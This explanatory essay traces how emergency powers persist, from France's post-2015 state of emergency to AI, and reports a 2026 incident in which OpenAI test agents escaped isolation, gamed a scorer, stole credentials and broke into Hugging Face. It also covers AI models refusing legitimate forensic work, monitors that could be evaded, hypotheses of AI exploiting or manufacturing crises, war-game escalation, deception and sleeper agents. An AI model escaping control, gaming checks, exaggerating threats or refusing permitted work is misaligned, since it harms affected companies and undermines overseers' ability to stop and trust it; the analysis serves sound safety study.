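On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the French government declared a state of emergency. It used a 1955 law from the Algerian War that lets the cabinet declare an emergency for 12 days. Only Parliament can extend it, which it did six times.

| Extension approved | New period | Circumstances |
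|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 3 months | Aftermath of the Paris attacks |
| February 2016 | 3 months | Continuing threat |
| May 2016 | 2 months | European football championship and Tour de France |
| July 2016 | 6 months | Truck attack in Nice |
| December 2016 | To 15 July 2017 | Presidential and parliamentary elections |
| July 2017 | To 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a replacement law |

The emergency let officials search homes without a judge's approval, confine people to their homes and ban demonstrations. Within weeks, they had used these powers to put climate activists under house arrest during the UN climate conference in Paris. Officials extended the powers to a new purpose while the emergency was still in force, which is a different kind of ratchet from the one in Higgs's diagram.

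France's parliament began to withdraw the powers in May 2016, when it extended the emergency without the search powers. On 14 July, President François Hollande said the emergency would end that month. That evening, a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency again and restored the search powers.

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, when a new antiterrorism law replaced some of its powers. The law let officials search homes, close places of worship, set up security zones and restrict where a suspect could go. Some of these powers were narrower than before. A judge now had to authorize a search, and officials could no longer order house arrest, only confine a suspect to an area at least as large as a municipality.

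The 2017 law included a sunset clause that would have ended these four powers on 31 December 2020. Parliament moved the date to 31 July 2021, then removed it in a law of 30 July 2021. A narrower version of the emergency powers thus became ordinary law almost six years after the attacks.

This fits Higgs's account fairly well. Officials gained experience with the powers, adjusted them to meet some objections and then argued that they still needed the powers. But France had also suffered more attacks, including the murder of the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in October 2020. Supporters could reasonably say that the danger had never ended, so keeping the powers was not a failure to return to normal. The two explanations are hard to separate because the government that wanted the powers also had the best information about the threat.

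### Algorithmic cameras for the Paris Olympics

France's next temporary security power came in a law of May 2023, which allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance. A program analyzes camera images and alerts an operator to preset events, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a dangerously dense crowd. The law banned facial recognition and left the response to people. The trial covered the 2024 Olympics and other large events, and was due to end on 31 March 2025, almost seven months after the Paralympics closed.

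An official evaluation found that the software's performance varied with the event and the location. Parliament still voted to extend the trial to March 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original subject of the transport security bill that contained it. The sunset clause therefore took effect, but the ruling was procedural and did not prevent another attempt to extend the trial.

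The government's bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, still before Parliament at the start of 2026, proposed a new extension of the camera software trial until the end of 2027, more than three years after the Paris Games. The trial is only a partial example of emergency delegation, since the Olympics were planned and the software had no authority to act. It shows more clearly how a temporary trial can move from one event to the next. Poor results may even help its supporters, who can say that the software needs more testing.

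### Powers that lapsed or lost their legal basis

Some emergency powers do end. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let investigators obtain a wide range of business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times, then banned the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The section expired in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on new terms.

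The lapse was only partial, because investigators could still use the section in investigations that had begun before it expired, and a narrower rule from before 2001 came back into force. The lapse had also taken more than 18 years to happen. But without the sunset clause, the same political deadlock would have left the power in place.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and most of those still in force expired in March 2022. The government wanted to return to normal, so the deadline met little resistance. The French antiterrorism powers also had a deadline, but a majority in Parliament wanted to keep them. A sunset clause requires supporters of a power to win another vote to keep it, so such clauses are most useful when the legislature is divided.

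According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a 1945 Michigan law let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely, and the state's Supreme Court struck it down during the pandemic. Within days, the state's health department issued new restrictions under a separate public health law. The policy continued after the ruling, but officials had to find another legal basis for it.

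Pennsylvania's voters changed their constitution in 2021 to limit emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also set limits. These cases contradict the simplest version of the ratchet, because the governors ended the crisis with less emergency authority than they had before it. The governors' use of their powers drew attention to them and gave opponents a reason to act. The Cato Institute complains that the reforms came too late and were unnecessarily partisan, but without a crisis, a law that few people had noticed since 1945 might never have changed.

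### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app, and later a small wearable device, recorded which users had been close to each other, so that health workers could warn people exposed to the virus. The government had assured the public that it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, after most residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case.

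The police needed no new law to get this access. Singapore's ordinary criminal procedure code already let them demand data, and the pandemic health program had collected new data. A sunset clause on the program's powers would not have ended police access unless it also required officials to delete the records.

After public criticism, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism, and set penalties for misuse. The law narrowed what the police could do, but it also confirmed a use that the government had originally promised not to allow. The authorities closed the program in 2023, after its medical purpose had ended, and deleted the data except for records from the murder case.

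### Why AI may be harder to withdraw

When Section 215 expired, the older rule came back automatically. An organization that revokes an AI system's authority has no such fallback unless it has kept people who can do the work. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override, which means someone can stop the machine, from operational fallback, which means the organization can still perform its essential tasks afterward. If operators no longer practice and other sources of information have disappeared, switching the system off may only remove something they depend on.

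Staff numbers can fall without anyone deciding to make the delegation permanent. Suppose an agency has 100 caseworkers when it gives their decisions to software. If 15% of them leave each year and the agency replaces nobody, 61 remain after three years. They may also have lost some skill after three years of watching the software. If the agency then took back the decisions, at least 39% of the cases would have no caseworker, assuming the workload had not grown. Facebook could bring back its moderators within months largely because it had kept paying them.

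The organization may also have rebuilt its work around the software. In the same agency, managers might replace written case files with data fields that only the program uses, or promise the public an answer within an hour. A returning caseworker would then need a new form, a new deadline and perhaps a new budget. Each change can be reversed by itself, but somebody has to pay to reverse them all at once. The savings from the software appear in the budget, while much of the harm falls on people who received a wrong decision. This resembles the hidden costs that Higgs thought helped emergency controls survive.

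A supplier may control the model, the data format and the staff who can repair the system. This can make it hard to change suppliers or return to manual work, as with the Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude. A legislature does not depend on a supplier in this way when it repeals a law.

But authority given to AI can also be easier to withdraw. A manager can revoke it without winning a vote or a court case, and software has no career to protect. Withdrawal should be hardest where an emergency lasts for years, the organization saves money by cutting staff, and few people see the mistakes, and easiest where people keep doing part of the work by hand. The evidence for these predictions comes mostly from individual cases, because researchers have not measured what share of AI's emergency authority remains after the emergency, as economists have done for public spending.

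### AI crises and presidential power

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former US Justice Department lawyer, argues that emergencies caused by AI will expand presidential power. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he imagines a foreign state using AI to attack American power grids, banks and water systems. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency laws. AI then monitors network traffic and screens financial transactions. The crisis may end in 48 hours, but the monitoring systems stay in operation and provide a base for the next emergency.

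He argues that the constitutional system would allow this because the president can act before Congress does, secrecy hides the details, and courts usually defer when a president invokes national security. He also warns that the president's own AI systems might soon judge which threats count as emergencies. An official could then use their assessment to justify giving AI more authority.

Some of the history Rozenshtein cites complicates his argument. He says that emergencies used to limit presidential power because they were rare and temporary, but he also counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect. Emergency powers can therefore persist without AI, but AI could make it possible to use them continuously, because a few officials could monitor far more people than before. He also acknowledges that courts have sometimes refused to defer to the president, as in 1952, when the Supreme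 Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

The Cato Institute has a similar concern about state governors but worries that fear of AI could lead them to declare emergencies before a real one exists. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a disaster is declared, these laws may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or take private property. A governor could also use these powers to shut down a dangerous AI system, so expanding a governor's authority might reduce the authority AI holds.

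## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI responded by shutting down models, cutting network access and pausing some training. But people at both companies and the outside investigators relied heavily on AI to work out what had happened.

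### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was a language model with tools, working on its own task. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities.

The agents got around the isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated their behavior for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes only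 about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals a serious breach of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, then restarts its cyber tests on 7 July |
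| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No one at OpenAI intervenes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | The attacker is still unknown | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert points to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stops the tests and links them to the attack |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports |

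Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that it missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was the clearest opportunity to act. Staff had correctly traced the activity to a test that they had the authority and time to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July breach didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They repaired the weaknesses they had found, and the agents found others within a day of the restart.

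### What the agents were trying to do

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents wanted to cheat on the test. They inferred that the agents expected to find solutions on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but think the main aim was to understand the scorer, the program that graded the agents' work.

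To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. Within about four hours, the agents worked out how to produce flags without breaking in. But a published paper on ExploitGym suggested that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this check, which led to the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

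Wijk and colleagues have better evidence about motive because they could read the reasoning the models wrote while working, whereas Hugging Face saw mainly the agents' actions. The accounts also overlap. Greenblatt says the agents' other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test.

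The agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense that they pursued goals OpenAI had not intended. It is less clear whether they were influence-seeking, although they did things that an influence-seeking system would also do. They collected passwords, created administrator accounts and shared access with one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some stopped reasoning about their own task and instead sought access that might be useful to the others.

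But such a system would tend to seek influence whatever its task, while the test can explain most of this behavior. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents kept trying tasks they could not solve honestly. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they experimented with falsifying their own records to fool the scorer. Some agents refused to join the attack, calling it unethical.

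OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. The company thinks this may have contributed to the attack. The finding supports part of Christiano's argument that training can favor unintended behavior if it scores well, but it does not show that the model would have sought power for its own sake.

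OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the behavior depends strongly on the setting. But that reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 5% of agents attacked something without the ChatGPT setup and 0.05% did so with it, a run of 20,000 agents would still include about 10 attackers, which could recruit others.

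In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Good evidence points to a systems problem. OpenAI already had automated monitors that check a model's reasoning for misconduct, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better monitoring would have given people a chance to stop the attack, but the lack of it does not explain why hundreds of agents joined.

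### Four days to stop, another week to identify

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to noze, the first took place early on 9 July and the last on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

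Several of the company's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time or gave them high enough priority. The break-in also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Identifying the source of the attack took another week. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the tests. On 20 July, the companies compared stolen passwords and found that they were probably investigating the same attack. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete, since the alert came three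 days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

The delay mattered because only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and for a week it did not know what they were doing. Hugging Face could do no more than close its own systems to them. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

### Investigating AI with AI

Hugging Face relied on AI for much of its defense. Language models sorted its security alerts, and the company says this system first detected the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyze the log of the attack, which it says took hours instead of days. A person spending one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would have needed about 293 hours, or 37 eight-hour shifts.

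The first models Hugging Face tried for this work refused much of it. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The material contained real attack commands, and the models' safety rules did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers.

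Hugging Face changed systems under emergency pressure, and it now advises others to vet a suitable model beforehand. But the change is weak evidence of authority being delegated to AI in an emergency, because the company already used AI to sort alerts and the new model analyzed evidence rather than deciding what to shut down. The danger was that the model would overlook a stolen password, which would then remain in use. As a precaution, Hugging Face also replaced passwords and keys beyond those it knew the agents had taken, which made it less dependent on the model's analysis.

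The outside investigators had a similar problem. They received about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. If all three had read for eight hours on each of those days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", which is why their counts are estimates. They also read some of the evidence themselves.

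OpenAI also restricted what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report gives 26 June as the formal start, but almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The earlier warnings in training and the quality of OpenAI's response were outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report, although the investigators say they note in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions.

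According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would like future independent investigations to trace misconduct back to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### The first pause and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's immediate response reduced what its agents could do. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research systems involved. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. On 25 July it ended training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack.

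OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, while other work was slowly resuming under new controls. The company said the changes had caused significant costs and delays.

It also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff could let the test continue after an alert. A pause can waste computing time, but it is much easier to reverse than an attack on another company.

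Agents could still do a lot before a thirty-minute deadline. On 11 July, the busiest day, Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions, or about 160 every half hour. OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. This would give machines new authority, but only to stop other machines, much as exchanges let software halt trading automatically. A false alarm would interrupt research, while a monitor that missed an attack might leave staff thinking that nothing was wrong.

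### The September escape

The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

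During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in some cases, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found. Using AI made sense because human testers might have missed weaknesses that agents could exploit. OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also let agents hide from its monitors, but that does not prove that no such route exists, particularly for a more capable model.

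California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation he began in September. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. No court has tested this account. If it is right, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting escapes since July but was still slow to stop them. Two hours would be four times the limit OpenAI announced in August, although the company may not have classed the alert as one of the most severe.

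The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Outsiders who counted only the published incidents would have missed about two-thirds of the total. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and openly, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Its statements confirm that safety measures slowed its research, which gave it a reason to resume quickly, but they do not show that this pressure shortened either pause. Eleven days could mean that OpenAI hurried or that the faults were quick to fix.

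The financial penalty may add little pressure in the other direction. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the injunction California also wants could restrict OpenAI's work much more than the penalty would.

### Tighter control, more automated checking

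OpenAI's response contradicts the expectation that an emergency will lead an organization to give AI more authority, probably because its own agents had caused the emergency. OpenAI could reduce the danger by stopping them, whereas a Patriot crew under missile attack can make the danger worse by switching off the machine. The main downside of stopping the agents was delayed research, rather than patients without treatment or a city without defenses.

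The general claim fits the work of checking better. Hugging Face and the outside investigators turned to AI because there was too much for people to read, and OpenAI made automated monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. As with Facebook's ranking of posts for review, this helps human oversight only if the software picks out the right events.

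Some of the added control has lasted. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it kept internet access closed, although some agents had had it before. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

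## Whether an AI system could exploit or cause an emergency

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face lost access because of the emergency they caused. A misaligned AI system might gain more from an emergency, either by getting away with behavior that people would normally stop or by receiving authority that they would normally withhold. There is much less evidence for this than for the claim that emergencies weaken human oversight.

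### Three hypotheses

The hypothesis that assumes the least is that a crisis exposes a fault in a system. The system fails in conditions its developers did not prepare it for, without having any plan involving the crisis. For example, the Patriot air defense system's software labeled a descending British jet as a missile.

The opportunism hypothesis is that a misaligned system behaves well while people can correct it, then pursues its own goals when a crisis makes doing so safer or more rewarding. The manufactured-crisis hypothesis is that a system causes, worsens or exaggerates an emergency because people are likely to respond by giving it more authority.

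| What must be true | Exposed fault | Opportunism | Manufactured crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Any, including the intended ones | A goal that people would stop it from pursuing | A goal that more authority would serve |
| Knowledge | None about the crisis | That oversight has weakened | How people react to emergencies and what authority they would hand over |
| Abilities | Enough to do harm by failing | Behaving well until the right moment, and recognizing it | Misleading people or disrupting something without getting caught |
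| Access | Whatever its normal job provides | Something useful that it can reach during the crisis | People who rely on its advice, or equipment whose failure would alarm them |

Manufacturing a crisis requires the most, but exaggerating one takes much less access than causing one. An adviser only needs somebody who believes it.

Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an AI system to bring about an existential catastrophe by itself: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A system without persistence, such as one that keeps no memory between conversations or one whose developer replaces it every few months, would have trouble carrying out a plan that depends on a crisis years away.

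Christiano gives the main argument for opportunism in his talk on AI takeover. As long as takeover is impossible, a misaligned system gains nothing from trying, because people or other AI systems will stop it. He compares the situation to a revolt, which is worth joining only if enough others join. A war could change this by making misbehavior harder to detect and correct. As some systems misbehaved, others would have more reason to do the same. He calls these outcomes plausible but speculative and puts their likelihood in the "tens of percent".

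Training might not remove the problem. Christiano says that if developers penalize every small misdeed they catch, a system could learn to behave well, or it could learn to misbehave only when nobody can respond. He does not know which is more likely. Both kinds of system would look the same until a time came when nobody could respond.

A crisis could make misbehavior the better choice for an AI system, even if its goals stay the same, by raising the chance of success. Suppose successful misbehavior is worth 100 to the system, getting caught is worth −20, and continuing to behave well is worth 10. With a 5% chance of success, misbehaving has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20, or −14, so the system does better by behaving well. If a crisis raises the chance to 30%, the expected value of misbehaving rises to 16, which is more than 10. But if continuing to behave well were worth 20,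 the system would still do better by behaving well during the crisis.

### An adviser that overstates a threat

In a hypothetical example, a national emergency center uses an AI adviser to read fault reports from water companies. Several pumps fail in one week. The adviser tells the responsible minister that a coordinated attack is almost certain and that more pumps will fail within hours, but leaves out the reports in which companies blame ordinary wear.

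An engineer must normally approve every instruction the adviser sends to a water company. The adviser recommends suspending these approvals for 24 hours, and the minister agrees. The next day, the adviser reports that the threat continues.

| Step | Why it works | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser overstates the threat | Nobody else reads the original reports | An analyst who phones the water companies |
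| The minister believes it | Every briefing repeats the adviser's summary | A second assessment by people who have not seen the summary |
| The minister suspends approvals | One person can decide alone | A second official who must agree and has other sources |
| The adviser gives instructions directly | The companies carry them out automatically | Company engineers who can refuse them |
| The suspension continues | The adviser provides the evidence for renewing it | An end date, and a renewal decision based on other evidence |

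The safeguards protect much better if they are independent. Suppose three of them would each stop a false warning 70% of the time. If they fail independently, only 2.7% of false warnings get past all three. If all three rely on the adviser's summary, they may fail together, and up to 30% get through. Checking also takes time, which could be harmful if the attack is real, but a ten-minute phone call is a small delay when the predicted failures are hours away.

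The same events could happen even if the adviser had no plan to gain authority. If it had learned mostly from reports of real attacks, it might see attacks everywhere, which would be an exposed fault. The minister does not need to know which explanation is right, because a call to the water companies would show that the warning was false in either case.

The center could also bar an adviser from receiving any authority it recommends releasing. If the emergency powers went to a team of engineers instead, the adviser would gain no authority by raising a false alarm. This rule would help only against a manufactured crisis, because the adviser could still raise a false alarm by mistake.

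Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, study how AI could influence decisions to go to war, either through automated self-defense or by advising leaders. They argue that the danger lies in leaders handing over responsibility, not in AI escaping human control, and that leaders would do so because a fluent system seems to reason and seek the truth. On this view, the danger would lie in the minister's decision, which could give the adviser authority it never sought. Misalignment could still be a danger, since a misaligned system could more easily mislead a leader who defers too readily.

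### Simulated wars

The most direct evidence about AI advice in a crisis comes from war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one language model at a time played all eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces.

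Models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. When the game began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched them about 7% of the time. These models are now obsolete, and the researchers described their work as a proof of concept. They had also given some countries conflicting aims, which made peace harder.

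In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Pairs of models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

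All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Payne recorded three instances, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, but a rule that occasionally made a model's choice more extreme, to imitate accidents, changed them to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time available, since a model that seems restrained without a deadline may not stay restrained with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

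*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test and collected many more answers, about 380,000 in total. Eight models advised real countries in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, choosing from a fixed list of options. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

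The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about a third of 20-turn games. Payne's rates are still much higher than that, perhaps because his models faced opponents who were also escalating.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

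The researchers also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models. The test could not separate the effect of the danger from the effect of mentioning a strike. It also left out options such as asking for more information, and had no human experts for comparison.

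Language may also affect how a model behaves. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. A model's restraint in one language is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

### Why escalation is not a plan to gain power

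Launching a nuclear attack in a game does not show that a model seeks power for itself. The researchers told the model to lead a country, and any territory it won belonged to that country. Winning did not give the model more computing power, freedom from retraining or authority over the researchers.

These results are better evidence that a crisis can expose a model's flaws than that a model would exploit a crisis. A model that escalates too readily could give terrible advice in a real crisis while trying only to do its job. Even GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline doesn't show opportunism, because a losing player has more reason to gamble on the final turn. The same assigned goal could produce its behavior both with and without a deadline.

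Testing whether an AI would manufacture a crisis would require a different experiment. Researchers could give an AI adviser the same ambiguous reports many times. In half the runs, a warning would give the adviser more authority, and in the other half it would give that authority to a human team. If the adviser overstated the threat in 12% of the runs where it stood to gain authority and 4% of the runs where the human team did, that would be evidence that the prospect of authority influenced its warnings. A high rate in both groups would suggest poor judgment instead.

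### Deception under pressure

The models in Payne's games also used deception. Their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time on average. At low levels of conflict, Claude's matched in 84% of cases. Once a crisis grew more serious, Claude usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents did not adapt. An opportunistic AI would need this ability to build trust when little is at stake and break it when more is. But the games allowed deception and rewarded winning, so Claude's behavior in them does not show that it would deceive its own users.

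In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, GPT-4 played a stock trader whose managers were pressing it for better results. It often traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason for the trade from the managers. The deception served the task they had given it and did not gain the model any authority.

Opportunism also requires a system to recognize when people are watching. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* collects evidence that some models change their behavior when they detect a test. Researchers have also deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears. This shows that such hidden behavior is possible, but not that it arises without deliberate training. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the institute wrote that there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential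 to escape human control.

### Could an AI adviser persuade a minister?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 online conversations. One group of persuaders was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and researched them beforehand. Talking with a debater raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a neutral chat did. Talking with AI raised it by 4.6 points more than talking with a debater did.

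The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at noticing inaccurate ones.

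In a test that also involved real money, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. The researchers had told the AI to persuade people, so the results show what it can do when asked, but not whether it would try to influence anyone on its own.

AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion but less so about emergencies, because a minister needs to believe an AI adviser only long enough to suspend approvals. But the participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with a stranger, whereas a minister would have to answer for the decision and has colleagues who can object. If the adviser persuades through the number of claims it makes, limiting it to a one-page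 briefing might remove much of its advantage.

### Real cases and human precedents

There is no well-documented case of an AI system causing or exaggerating an emergency to gain authority. AI agents caused a real emergency in the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators found another motive. The false intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship had effects closer to those of such a case, but reports describe it as an error, and nothing suggests that the model would have gained authority from it.

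The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that no AI system has deliberately exaggerated an emergency, because a successful exaggeration would look like an honest mistake or a justified warning, particularly if nobody kept the original data. But a claim that a system had done this deliberately would need evidence of motive, such as records of its reasoning or repeated tests in which its warnings grew stronger when it stood to gain more authority.

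People have used false or exaggerated threats to gain power. In September 1931, Japanese army officers in Manchuria blew up a section of railway near Mukden and blamed Chinese forces. The government in Tokyo had not authorized the explosion or the invasion that followed, but it accepted the results. This case closely fits the manufactured-crisis hypothesis, with the officers in the role of the AI system. But the officers already commanded troops, so they could seize territory without first persuading anyone to give them authority.

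The Gulf of Tonkin incident is a better comparison for an AI adviser. On 4 August 1964, two days after a real clash with North Vietnamese boats, US Navy ships reported a second attack. Captain John Herrick, who commanded them from the destroyer USS Maddox, soon warned that many of the reported contacts seemed doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night. Three days later, Congress authorized him to use military force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against.

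The second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, later concluded that the agency's staff had misread intercepted messages and then presented the evidence selectively. He thought they were probably covering up a mistake, not trying to start a war. So even when a person gives a misleading warning, it may reveal little about their aims.

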